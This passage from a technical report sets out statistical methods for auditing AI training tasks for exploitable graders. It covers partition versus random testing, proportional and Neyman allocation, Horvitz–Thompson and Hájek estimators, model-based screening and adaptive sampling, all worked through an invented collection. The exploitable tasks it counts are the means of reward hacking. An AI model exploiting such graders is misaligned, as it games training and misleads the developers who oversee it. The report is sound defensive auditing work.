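Software testers have long faced a similar choice, because a program has far more possible inputs than anyone can run. An input that makes the program fail corresponds to an exploitable task. Partition testing divides the inputs into groups and tests some from every group, while random testing ignores the groups. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the debate to two books of the late 1970s. Myers thought random testing was probably the poorest method, but Thayer and colleagues recommended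 it for a program's final tests.

*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) used simulations to compare partition testing with random testing. The inputs were divided into 25 or 50 groups, with one test in each. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise failed on less than 5% of its inputs. Partition testing did only slightly better than the same number of random tests, and in one case 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective, because dividing the inputs takes effort.

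Hamlet and Taylor expected to find settings where partition testing was clearly better. They varied the number of groups, the number of tests per group and the failure rates, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. The results were different when they modelled small groups that random tests rarely reach. If these groups failed on one input in a thousand, partition testing had a 2% chance of finding a failure. At one in 100,000, it only matched random testing, at 0.025%. If the small groups never failed, its chance fell to a fifth of that, because most of its tests went to groups with no failures.

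Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. Making the groups internally uniform, though very useful for estimating a rate, mattered much less. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code with a history of failure, code by the least experienced programmer, late design changes, and anything that makes its author uneasy. A risk score for training tasks follows the same logic.

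Nair, James and colleagues (1998) argue in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing are wrong.

Audits also differ from software testing in how much effort inspection takes relative to grouping. Duran and Ntafos's case for random testing depends on tests taking little work compared with forming groups. An expert can take two hours to inspect a training task, while a developer can usually sort tasks by grader type from existing records. Even a small gain per inspection could therefore justify the work of forming strata.

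### When proportional allocation cannot do worse

Simulations could not settle whether dividing the inputs is ever guaranteed to help. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) shows mathematically that partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or much worse. It is never worse if all groups have the same size and receive the same number of tests. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) extends this guarantee to groups of any size, provided that the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size.

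The guarantee has four conditions:

- The groups do not overlap and together cover all the inputs.
- Each group's share of the tests is exactly its share of the inputs.
- Every input within a group is equally likely to be drawn.
- The draws are independent and with replacement.

Under these conditions, proportional allocation has at least as high a chance of finding a failure as the same number of random tests, wherever the failures lie. The reason is a standard inequality between two kinds of average. Let W_h be group h's share of the inputs and p the overall failure rate. A random test misses with probability 1 − p, which is the weighted arithmetic mean of the groups' values of 1 − p_h. Under proportional allocation, the weighted geometric mean takes its place, and a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers:

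Π (1 − p_h)^(n W_h) ≤ (Σ W_h (1 − p_h))^n = (1 − p)^n

The left side is the chance that proportional allocation misses every failure, and the right side is the chance that random testing does. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*, note that the two are equal only when every group has the same failure rate. Chen, Tse and Yu also report a proof of the converse, that any other division does worse than random testing for some arrangement of failures. Proportional allocation is therefore the only safe choice for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are.

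A real audit meets these conditions only approximately. Auditors draw without replacement, and Leung and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail. In their example, 1,000 inputs are split into groups of 400 and 600, each with two failing inputs. Ten random tests find a failure with probability 3.946%, while a proportional division, with four tests in the first group and six in the second, finds one with probability 3.944%. (The article misplaces the decimal point in both figures.) Rounding to whole numbers can also break the guarantee, but in simulations that Chen, Tse and Yu describe, about 99% of near-proportional divisions had a higher average chance of finding a failure than random testing.

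Proportional allocation usually improves only slightly on random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu cite an experiment with errors planted in published programs, where a refined form of proportional allocation beat random testing by 7.5% on average and by 27% at most. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation makes partition testing, the stronger method, behave like random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu replied that partition testing is not always stronger, and that proportional allocation protects it from its worst results. In the invented collection, however, proportional allocation offers only that protection against a rare exploit. An auditor has about an 18% chance of finding the exploit on five of B's tasks with either proportional allocation or random sampling.

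### Wrong guesses about risk

How well an uneven division works depends on how accurately the auditor guesses each stratum's flaw rate. Suppose the developer has repaired most of stratum D, lowering its flaw rate to 2%, but the auditor still relies on the old recorded rate of 50%. Using all 400 inspections there would find 8 exploitable tasks on average, compared with about 21 under proportional allocation.

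An auditor who checks results along the way would notice this mistake early. If D's flaw rate really were 50%, the chance of finding nothing in 20 inspections would be about one in a million. But if the auditor makes the opposite mistake, considering B safe and inspecting none of it, no result from the audit can reveal the error.

The aim of the audit determines how accurate the auditor's guess has to be. Suppose a severe exploit affects 20 tasks, all in D or all in A, and the auditor suspects D. The auditor could inspect a random sample of 400 tasks, or put 300 inspections in D and spread the other 100 proportionally, for a total of 305 in D and 60 in A.

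| Division | Chance of catching it if it is in D | Chance of catching it if it is in A |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 400 | 56% | 56% |
| 300 in D, 100 spread proportionally | nearly 100% | 18% |

Let t be the probability that the exploit is in D. The uneven division then catches it with probability t + 0.18(1 − t), which exceeds random sampling's 56% only if t is above about 46%. If the auditor instead wants to find as many of the 20 tasks as possible, t only needs to exceed 5%, D's share of the whole collection. This is because the uneven division finds 12.2 of them on average if they are in D and 0.2 if they are in A, while random sampling finds 0.8 either way. A risk score can therefore be good enough for collecting exploitable tasks but much too weak for a search where the main danger is missing the exploit altogether.

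### Concentrating or spreading inspections

Concentrating on high-risk strata makes most sense when the risk score is based on evidence and the developer will repair whatever the auditor finds. In the example, it finds more than six times as many exploitable tasks as proportional allocation. Theory also suggests that knowing where failures are is unusually valuable. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that knowing the size and shape of a program's failing regions, but not their location, can at best halve the number of tests needed to find a failure. This limit does not apply when the tester has even partial knowledge of the location.

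One reason to spread inspections across groups is that risk scores rest largely on known exploits, so a new kind may well appear among tasks with low scores. Chan and colleagues note that testers do not put every test in the group with the highest failure rate, even though this would maximize both the expected number of finds and the chance of finding at least one, because they want to find all the faults, which are unlikely to lie in one group. Chen, Tse and Yu add that testers will probably find a failure in a group with a very high failure rate under almost any division, so they should guard against less favourable cases. This argument is strong for finding at least one failure, but weaker for an auditor who wants to repair hundreds of tasks, since a few inspections in D will not locate all 250 of its exploitable tasks.

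The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the scores. The auditor can gather evidence on this by inspecting some low-scoring tasks at random. If these tasks are exploitable more often than their scores suggest, the auditor should move inspections away from the supposed high-risk strata. Finding no exploits justifies only limited confidence, since 50 inspections in B would miss the exploit on five tasks about 90% of the time.

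Chen, Tse and Yu describe a simple procedure for the inspections that the auditor spreads across strata. The auditor inspects one task in each stratum, then repeatedly inspects another from the stratum with the smallest inspected fraction. The division approaches proportional allocation as inspections continue, and the auditor can stop early without having neglected a large stratum.

### Withdrawing a stratum instead of sampling it

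If most of a stratum is broken, the developer may do better to withdraw all of it from training. Suppose 98% of D's 500 tasks were exploitable. Inspecting every task at two hours each would take 1,000 hours and identify ten sound ones, or 100 hours per sound task. In general, inspection takes c_h / (1 − p_h) hours per sound task. If building a new task takes less time than that, inspecting the stratum just to save its sound tasks is a poor use of time.

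At D's actual rate of 50%, inspection takes four hours for each sound task it identifies, so the choice is less clear. Withdrawing the stratum would remove all 250 exploitable tasks without further inspections, but would also lose 250 sound ones. The auditor could then use the 400 inspections on C and find about 80 more exploitable tasks. Withdrawing D and repairing those 80 would remove the source of 9.5 of the original 14.7 points of episode-weighted exposure, compared with 6 points from using all the inspections on D.

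Repairing D may be better than withdrawing it if one faulty grader accounts for most of its exploits, since correcting that grader could save the whole stratum with little work. A few inspections in D are therefore worthwhile before the developer withdraws it, to confirm the high flaw rate and to see whether the exploits have a common cause.

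## Sampling theory: valid overall rates from a risk-weighted sample

An auditor often wants the same inspections to produce a long list of exploits to repair and a reliable estimate of the flaw rate for the whole collection. Risk-weighted sampling, which gives tasks with higher risk scores a higher chance of inspection, can do both if the auditor corrects for the unequal chances afterwards.

### Why the raw rate is wrong

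Suppose the auditor of the invented collection inspects 100, 40, 110 and 150 tasks in strata A, B, C and D, and finds an average of 5, 0.4, 22 and 75 exploitable tasks. The raw rate is 102.4 out of 400, or 25.6%, more than three times the true rate of 7.75%. Every inspection was accurate, but the raw rate is too high because D supplies 37.5% of the sample and only 5% of the collection.

Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, give a formula for this kind of error in survey experiments, where the quantity of interest is the effect of a treatment. Applied to training tasks, it reads

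expected raw rate − true rate = (1/N) Σ (π_i / π̄ − 1) y_i

where π_i is task i's inclusion probability, π̄ is the average inclusion probability, and y_i is 1 if the task is exploitable and 0 otherwise. The right side is the covariance between a task's relative chance of inspection and its being exploitable. Here π̄ is 0.04, and a task in D has a probability of 0.3, or 7.5 times the average. D alone accounts for 16.25 of the 17.85 points of error. The error would be zero if exploitable tasks were no likelier than others to enter the sample, so a better risk score makes the raw rate more misleading.

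Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of the collection brings the average estimate back to 7.75%, with a standard error of 1.43 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 tasks has a standard error of 1.34 points but yields only 31 exploitable tasks. The risk-weighted sample is therefore slightly less precise but yields more than three times as many exploitable tasks, and about 60 more inspections in the same proportions would recover the lost precision. The estimate describes the collection before repairs. If the developer repairs the 102 exploitable tasks it found, the remaining rate is about 6.7%.

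### A separate inclusion probability for each task

A risk score may differ from task to task instead of from stratum to stratum. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952, handles this case:

estimate = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the inspected tasks. Each exploitable task in the sample counts as 1/π_i tasks. One from D, with a probability of 0.3, counts as 3.3 tasks, and one from B, with a probability of 0.016, counts as 62.5. An exploitable task adds 1/π_i to the sum with probability π_i and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly 1. The estimate is therefore right on average, however good or bad the risk scores are. When every task in a stratum has the same probability, it equals the weighted estimate above.

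The simplest way to draw such a sample is Poisson sampling, which tosses a separate biased coin for each task. With the probabilities above, the number of inspections would usually vary between 363 and 437, which is awkward for an auditor with a budget of 400. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) recommends conditional Poisson sampling instead. In principle, the auditor repeats the set of coin tosses until exactly 400 tasks come up, using coins adjusted so that each task keeps its intended inclusion probability. The paper proves that in large collections the variance of the estimate is never higher than with ordinary Poisson sampling.

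The Horvitz–Thompson estimate has an odd weakness. As Miratrix and colleagues point out, a sample that happens to contain too many rarely selected units inflates the estimate, even if all units are identical. If every task in the collection were exploitable, the formula could return 93% or 107%. The Hájek estimator removes this problem by dividing by the sample's total weight instead of by N:

estimate = (Σ y_i / π_i) / (Σ 1 / π_i)

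It is slightly biased, but by the approximation that Miratrix and colleagues give, the bias in the example is only about 0.02 points.

When flaws are rare, the two estimators are almost equally precise for the flaw rate. In the example, both have a standard error of about 1.46 points under Poisson sampling. For the share of sound tasks, which is 92.25%, the standard error is 7.0 points with Horvitz–Thompson but still 1.46 with Hájek. Hájek therefore seems the better default when the total weight varies from sample to sample, but its margins of error need more care. In tests on market data, *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) reports that Horvitz–Thompson intervals contained the true value more often than Hájek intervals, even though Horvitz–Thompson had about twice the average error.

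### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors have used uneven probabilities for decades. Around the late 1950s, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began to look for a sampling method suited to accounts in which nearly every entry is correct. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes the method that grew out of his work with the statistician Frederick Stephan, now called monetary-unit or dollar-unit sampling. The auditor samples individual dollars and examines whichever entry each sampled dollar belongs to:

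1. Add up the recorded amounts of all entries, one after another, to a total of Y dollars.
2. For n selections, pick dollars at a fixed interval of Y/n along this running total.
3. Examine the entry that contains each selected dollar.
4. Examine separately any entry larger than the interval, since its selection is certain, and any entry recorded as zero, since it can never come up.

An entry's chance of selection is then proportional to its recorded amount. The method suits accounts because large entries are more often wrong. In one set of audits of money owed by customers, the median error rate was 2.4% per entry and 4.0% per dollar.

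For training tasks, episodes can take the place of dollars. Suppose a training run has a million episodes. The auditor lists them task by task, picks every 2,500th, and inspects the task each one belongs to. A task in D receives 300 episodes, so its inclusion probability is 300/2,500, or 0.12. A task with more than 2,500 episodes is certain to be sampled, and a task the model has not yet attempted needs a separate check.

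In the example, sampling by episodes gives the strata about 160, 80, 100 and 60 inspections. The auditor finds 59 exploitable tasks on average, a raw rate of 14.7%. This equals the episode-weighted flaw rate because each task's chance of inspection matches its weight in that rate. The standard error is about 1.57 points. To estimate the task-level rate from the same inspections, the auditor has to reweight them, which gives a standard error of 1.19 points, slightly better than under proportional allocation. Sampling by episodes is a good choice for an auditor who wants both rates, and it requires no guesses about flaw rates.

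### The conditions for a valid estimate

The weighted estimates require that every task have a positive inclusion probability, that the auditor know that probability, and that the sample be drawn at random with those probabilities. An auditor who allots 100 inspections to stratum A and then picks the 100 most suspicious-looking tasks does not meet these conditions. Dividing by 100/6,000 does not correct for this selection, because the tasks picked had an inclusion probability of 1 and the rest had a probability of 0.

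The US standard for financial audits of public companies is looser on this point. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) *AS 2315* says that all items should have an opportunity to be selected, but it accepts "haphazard" as well as random selection. With haphazard selection, auditors don't know each item's probability of being selected, so they can't calculate a margin of error.

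Some selected tasks may be impossible to inspect, for instance because the environment no longer starts. Silently dropping them changes the inclusion probabilities. The PCAOB standard's rule for missing documents also applies here. The auditor counts the unexamined items as faulty and checks whether the conclusion changes. If 8 of the 100 tasks drawn from A would not start, counting them as exploitable would raise the estimate by 4.8 percentage points. That is too much to ignore, so the auditor would need to get those environments running.

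### Strata that nobody samples

If a stratum has no inspections, its flaw rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate then lies between two bounds:

lower bound = Σ W_h r_h over the sampled strata

upper bound = lower bound + Σ W_h over the unsampled strata

If an auditor inspects only D, which holds 5% of the tasks, and finds a flaw rate of 50%, the overall rate could be anywhere between 2.5% and 97.5%, because the other 95% of tasks could be all sound or all exploitable. More inspections in D would not narrow this range. The auditor could lower the upper bound to 50% by assuming that no other stratum is worse than D, but would have no inspections outside D to support that assumption.

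Leaving out even the safest stratum makes the overall rate much less certain. If the auditor samples A, C and D but skips B, that rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%, because B holds a quarter of the tasks. A few dozen random inspections in B would remove most of this uncertainty.

Certainty takes just as much inspection in financial audits. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that an auditor who accepts no risk of error should examine transactions from the largest down, and stop when the remainder is smaller than the permitted error. If episodes replace dollars, an auditor would have to inspect 9,250 of the 10,000 tasks to be certain of the episode-weighted rate to within 5 points. The 400 episode-weighted inspections described above give a margin of about 3 points either way at 95% confidence.

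### Very small inclusion probabilities

A stratum with only a few inspections meets the formal conditions, but each find there has a very large weight. In the division of 100, 40, 110 and 150, one find in B moves the overall estimate by 0.63 points, while one in D moves it by 0.03. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) says the estimator's main drawback is that its variance can be very large when some inclusion probabilities are very small. The table compares several divisions of 400 inspections.

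| Inspections in A, B, C, D | Expected finds | Raw rate | Standard error after weighting (points) | Largest shift from one find (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 31 | 7.75% | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| 160, 80, 100, 60 (by episodes) | 59 | 14.7% | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| 100, 40, 110, 150 | 102 | 25.6% | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| 120, 50, 20, 210 (half proportional, half in D) | 116 | 28.9% | 1.54 | 0.50 |
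| 5, 5, 40, 350 | 183 | 45.8% | 5.99 | 12.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 400 | 200 | 50% | bounds only | – |

The fifth division yields 67 more finds than the fourth, but its standard error is almost four times as large. With only five inspections in A, the auditor finds nothing there 77% of the time and usually arrives at an estimate near 4.5%. One find in A raises the estimate to about 16.5%. Over many audits the estimate averages the true rate of 7.75%, but it is rarely close to that rate in a single audit.

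The usual protection is a minimum selection probability. An auditor can draw a fraction λ of the inspections from the whole collection with equal probability and the rest by risk. No task then counts for more than 1/λ times its weight in a simple random sample. With λ at one half, as in the fourth division, one find can move the estimate by at most 0.5 points. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar floor for tax audits. It sorts tax returns into bins by predicted underpayment, favours the bins with higher predictions, draws at random within each bin, and guarantees every bin a minimum chance of selection.

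### When a stratum shows no flaws

With 40 inspections in B, the auditor finds no flaws there 67% of the time. When that happens, the usual formula gives B a standard error of zero. Financial auditors know this problem well, since a sample of 100 entries may contain two errors or none. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* calls intervals based on the normal distribution unreliable for such data.

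A better upper limit comes from asking how high the flaw rate p could be without making the result too surprising. Setting the chance that n inspections all find nothing, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no flaws in n inspections can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 40 inspections, the rule gives 7.5% and the exact formula gives 7.2%. B holds a quarter of the tasks, so it can add at most about 1.8 points to the overall rate, compared with 25 points if nobody had inspected it. Lowering the limit on B's own rate to 1% would take about 300 inspections with no flaws.

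If several strata show no flaws, each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in two limits at once, the auditor can compute each at 97.5%, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.

The approximation is poor for very small samples, which need the exact formula. The exact limit for A after five clean inspections is 45%, which could add 27 points to the overall rate.

### Choosing tasks as results come in

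Auditors naturally look further where they have found something. Like inspecting in waves, this can bias a simple estimate downward, even if every draw within a stratum is random.

Suppose the auditor inspects 20 tasks in stratum A, stops if all are sound, and otherwise inspects 80 more. If the true flaw rate is 5%, the auditor stops early 36% of the time and records a rate of zero. Otherwise, the rate recorded from the 100 tasks averages slightly above 5%, because the first 20 included at least one flaw. The average over all cases is 3.6%, which would lower the estimate for the whole collection by about 0.9 percentage points.

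Estimates from a predictive model can go wrong in a related way. When Henderson and colleagues simulated always auditing the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment, the model's estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%.

An auditor can follow leads and keep a valid estimate by choosing each task with a recorded probability. Before each inspection, the auditor gives every uninspected task a probability q_i, using anything learned so far, and draws one task at random accordingly. A fresh estimate of the overall rate is then

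(exploitable tasks found so far) / N + y_i / (N q_i)

The first term is known exactly, and the second is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the remainder. Each estimate is correct on average regardless of what happened before, provided that every uninspected task had some chance of selection.

An auditor who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a margin of error that allows for this. Shekhar and colleagues build intervals that remain valid at any stopping point. For each candidate overall rate m, they imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, before each draw, on whether the new estimate will lie above m. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The auditor rules out every m for which the money has reached £20, and the remaining values form the interval. With at least 95% probability, the interval contains the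 true rate at every stage of the audit, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval is wider than one the auditor would get by fixing the sample size in advance. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the same idea to election audits, where officials may go on examining ballots after confirming a result without raising the stated risk of error.

### Screening every task and correcting the screen

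It takes little effort to have a model attack every task in a collection, but some of its verdicts are wrong. Two-phase sampling uses these verdicts but does not require them to be correct. The auditor first screens all tasks with the model, then closely inspects random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged tasks.

Suppose a screen flags 1,000 tasks in the invented collection, of which 620 are exploitable and 380 are sound. Among the 9,000 unflagged tasks, 155 are exploitable. The auditor inspects 200 tasks from each group and finds that about 62% of the flagged sample and 1.7% of the unflagged sample are exploitable. The estimate starts from the screen's own rate and corrects it in both directions:

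- The screen flagged 10% of the collection.
- False alarms make up 38% of the flagged tasks, so the auditor subtracts 3.8 points.
- Missed exploits make up 1.7% of the unflagged tasks, so the auditor adds 1.55 points.

The result is 7.75%, with a standard error of 0.90 percentage points, and the auditor finds 127 exploitable tasks. No division by stratum in the table above has a standard error that low, and only the two with at least 350 inspections in D yield more exploitable tasks. The screen does so well because, in this invented case, it separates exploitable tasks from sound ones much better than grader type does.

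An auditor who inspects only flagged tasks, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-Bench Pro, can't estimate how many exploits the screen missed. In the example, the overall rate could then be anything from 6.2% to 96.2%. The unflagged sample is therefore necessary, though it is easy to neglect because 200 inspections there find only three or four exploitable tasks. Using just 20 of the 400 inspections on unflagged tasks would give a poor estimate, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

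Many screens give a score f_i between 0 and 1 instead of a flag. The general formula, the prediction-corrected or difference estimator, is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/N) Σ (y_i − f_i) / π_i

The first sum covers all tasks and the second only the inspected ones. Skalnes and Oberst trace the idea to survey statistics in the 1970s and note that researchers in causal inference and machine learning later arrived at it separately. The error of this estimate equals the Horvitz–Thompson error for the differences y_i − f_i, so the estimate is right on average even when the scores are inaccurate, but it is precise only when they are accurate. The scores must not depend on the inspections that correct them, because a model fitted to the inspected tasks would look more accurate on those tasks than on the rest.

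A worthless screen can increase the standard error in this formula. If a screen flagged a random tenth of the collection and the auditor corrected it with a simple random sample of 400, the standard error would be 2.0 points, compared with 1.34 without the screen. Treating the flagged and unflagged tasks as two strata and weighting their rates avoids this increase. Shekhar and colleagues offer another solution, which adjusts the weight given to the scores as results arrive and learns to ignore scores unrelated to the truth.

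The best inclusion probabilities for correcting a screen differ from the best ones for finding exploits. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, show that the ideal probability for correction is proportional to the typical size of a task's prediction error, which is Neyman's rule applied task by task. If a task's score f_i is a correct probability, the typical error is √(f_i(1 − f_i)). A task with a score of 0.5 should therefore be about five times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.99 or 0.01, whereas an auditor looking for exploits would inspect the task with 0.99 first. Ma and Candès also warn that following noisy scores too closely makes the estimate brittle. Their method makes the probabilities a smooth function of the scores, and they describe mixing in some uniform sampling as the more common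 safeguard.

### Reserving a random portion

The simplest protection is to set aside part of the budget for a plain random sample. The US Internal Revenue Service works this way. According to Henderson and colleagues, the agency estimates unpaid tax from a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. It audits suspicious returns separately and leaves those audits out of the estimate.

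In the example, the auditor might reserve 100 of the 400 inspections, divide them proportionally among the strata, and use the other 300 in D. From the reserve alone, the auditor can estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 2.44 percentage points. If the 300 are a random sample from D, including them with the proper weights lowers the standard error to 2.17. The audit finds about 158 exploitable tasks in total.

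The reserve is most valuable when the other 300 tasks are chosen by judgement, because nobody then knows their inclusion probabilities. The auditor can still estimate the overall rate from the reserve alone, even if the risk scores are wrong. Alternatively, the auditor can count the 300 tasks separately and project the sample only to the rest, as the PCAOB standard does for items that an auditor chooses to examine in full. If 200 of the 300 are exploitable, they contribute exactly 2 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 100 from the other 9,700 tasks then estimates the remaining 5.75 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points.

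This protection holds only if the auditor draws the reserve list using random numbers, inspects every task on it as thoroughly as the suspicious ones, and does not swap a dull task for a promising one. Stopping early on a reserve task because it looks sound would lower the estimate, and no weighting could correct for that.

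## Experiments on data with known answers: what uneven sampling gains

The gains calculated so far come from formulas and an invented collection. Researchers can measure gains on real data when they already know the answer for every item. They hide the answers, use a sampling rule to choose which ones to reveal, and estimate the overall rate from those. Revealing an answer takes no work, so they can repeat this many times and measure how far each rule's estimates usually are from the true rate. The studies below did this with photographs, online comments, medical records and tax returns, and their results only partly apply to training tasks.

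### Strata built from predictions

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy while revealing the correct labels of only a few images in each dataset, for instance 100. A misclassified image corresponds to an exploitable task. They predicted the chance that the classifier was right about each image, using either the classifier's own confidence or that of a larger model, then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata.

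On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. On Stanford Cars it needed about a fifth as many. On DMLab Frames, which contains images from a simulated environment, it did not reduce the number of labels needed, because the predictions for images the classifier got right mostly overlapped with those for images it got wrong.

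Reducing inspections tenfold requires predictions that separate exploitable tasks from the rest almost perfectly. In the invented collection, where 7.75% of tasks are exploitable, an auditor would need a score that splits the tasks into one group where about 95% are exploitable and another where about 0.4% are. Grouping tasks by grader type reduces the necessary inspections by only about a sixth.

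Strata based on predictions generally gave more precise estimates than strata based on what the images looked like. Fogliato and colleagues also prove that if the predicted chances are exactly right, grouping on anything else gains nothing under proportional allocation. For training tasks, this suggests using grader type, source and length to predict each task's chance of being exploitable, then forming strata from that prediction instead of creating one for every combination of features.

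Proportional allocation was at least as precise as simple random sampling throughout. Neyman allocation's results varied more because it also needs each stratum's standard deviation, which Fogliato and colleagues calculated from the predictions. On Stanford Cars, it was much more precise than proportional allocation because it assigned fewer labels to images that the classifier almost never got wrong. On Pascal VOC 2007, another photograph collection, the predictions were overconfident, so Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to the stratum with predicted chances near 100%, where the classifier made a fair number of mistakes. On some tasks it did worse than simple random sampling. An auditor who trusts a score that marks tasks as almost certainly sound could likewise check too few of them.

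Calibration largely solved the problem. It adjusts the predictions so that, for example, the classifier is right on 90% of the images with a predicted chance of 90%. With calibrated predictions from the larger model, Neyman allocation always did at least as well as simple random sampling, and on some tasks its squared error was less than a tenth as large. But Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the predictions with the known answers for a random half of each dataset, and an auditor with 400 inspections has no comparable set of known answers. Calibration hardly changed the strata, so proportional allocation did as well without it. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated.

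They also tested the prediction-corrected estimator on simple random samples. With uncalibrated predictions, it was sometimes much less precise than an estimator that ignored them. With calibrated predictions, it improved precision about as much as stratifying did, and combining the two added almost nothing. An auditor who has already formed fine strata from a screen's scores should therefore expect little benefit from also using those scores to correct the estimate.

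### Learning the variances during the audit

If the auditor has no trustworthy predictions, the strata's standard deviations have to come from the inspections themselves. Morikawa and colleagues designed TS-Neyman for this case. "TS" stands for Thompson sampling, a method of making decisions by drawing at random from the possibilities that the data still allow. It works as follows:

1. Inspect a few items in every stratum, at least two.
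2. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance at random. The draw equals (ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²) / χ², where s_h² is the variance among the n_h items inspected so far. The starting assumption counts as ν₀ extra observations with variance s₀². The divisor χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom, so draws vary widely after a few inspections and settle down after many.
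3. Calculate how much one more inspection would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if the draw were correct. This is proportional to N_h² × draw / (n_h(n_h + 1)).
4. Inspect one item from the stratum with the largest reduction, update that stratum's record, and return to step 2.

Suppose a pilot of 20 tasks in each stratum of the invented collection finds 0, 0, 4 and 10 exploitable ones. Neyman's formula would then give A no more inspections. Suppose also that the starting assumption in TS-Neyman counts as two observations with a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes/no property. A typical draw of the variance is then about 0.025 for A and 0.18 for C. Because A is six times as large as C and the stratum size is squared, one more inspection would reduce the variance of the overall estimate about five times as much in A as in C, so the next inspection almost always goes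 to A.

In this example, draws from A depend entirely on the starting assumption, because the sample from A contains no flaws. A smaller assumed variance would delay the return to A but not prevent it, since each inspection elsewhere lowers the value of the next one there.

Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population of 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates from 2% in the largest stratum to 35% in the smallest. They also replayed it on a real collection of online comments to estimate how often a text classifier was wrong. The strata for the comments were five equal groups ordered by the classifier's confidence, with the error rate falling from 31% in the least confident group to 2% in the most confident. The table gives each rule's squared error as a multiple of the squared error under the ideal Neyman division, over budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels.

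| Rule | Artificial population | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal numbers from each stratum | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Small pilot, then one fixed division | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Always the stratum with the largest estimated reduction | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

Values below 1 reflect chance in the simulations. The last rule did worse as the budget grew. With 2,000 labels for the comments, it used 1,506 on the least confident stratum, while the ideal division used 703 and TS-Neyman used 695. A rule that stops sampling a stratum after two lucky observations never corrects its estimate there, however many labels it uses elsewhere.

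TS-Neyman avoids these failures, but it gains little over proportional allocation. The five comment groups are equal in size, so drawing equal numbers from each is proportional allocation. TS-Neyman's squared error was only 7% to 14% lower than with equal draws. The study did not try proportional allocation on the artificial population, but by the variance formula its squared error there would be about 1.14 times the ideal, the same as TS-Neyman's worst result. An auditor therefore has much to gain from TS-Neyman if the alternative is dividing the budget after a small pilot, but less if it is proportional allocation.

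More initial inspections also help. In tests on continuous measurements, starting with five or ten observations per stratum instead of two brought even the last rule in the table to within 2% of the ideal, but rare yes/no flaws need many more initial observations.

The method chooses one item at a time and needs each result before the next choice. Engineers who inspect tasks in parallel for hours would not have each result in time. Morikawa and colleagues list delayed results and batches among the conditions that could still affect early choices.

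### A separate probability for each item

Ma and Candès tested their method, OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels), which makes each item's labelling probability a smooth function of how uncertain its prediction is. OPAL chooses the function with the smallest estimated variance for a given average number of labels, then applies the prediction-corrected estimator to the sample.

The experiments replayed the method 500 times at each budget on four datasets. They measured the result as an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen labels that would give the same precision without any predictions.

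- **Chest X-rays.** The aim was to compare how often patients under and over 40 have enlarged hearts. With labels for 10% to 20% of 19,596 patients, the effective sample size was up to nearly three times the number of labels.
- **Breast cancer images.** The model missed many cases of the subtype in question. Labelling in proportion to uncertainty, an earlier and simpler rule, gave no gain over random labels without predictions. OPAL still gained, mostly at the larger budgets.
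- **News headlines about global warming.** Updating the predictions after every 100 labels improved each method that used predictions. Even so, OPAL without updates did better than the simpler rule with them.
- **Protein structures.** Every method that used predictions had an effective sample size at least twice the number of labels. With fewer than 500 labels, however, the intervals from both uneven methods sometimes contained the true value less often than the promised 90%.

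The protein result suggests that the margin of error for an audit of 400 tasks may be too narrow, even if the sampling was done correctly, because it is calculated from so few unevenly weighted inspections.

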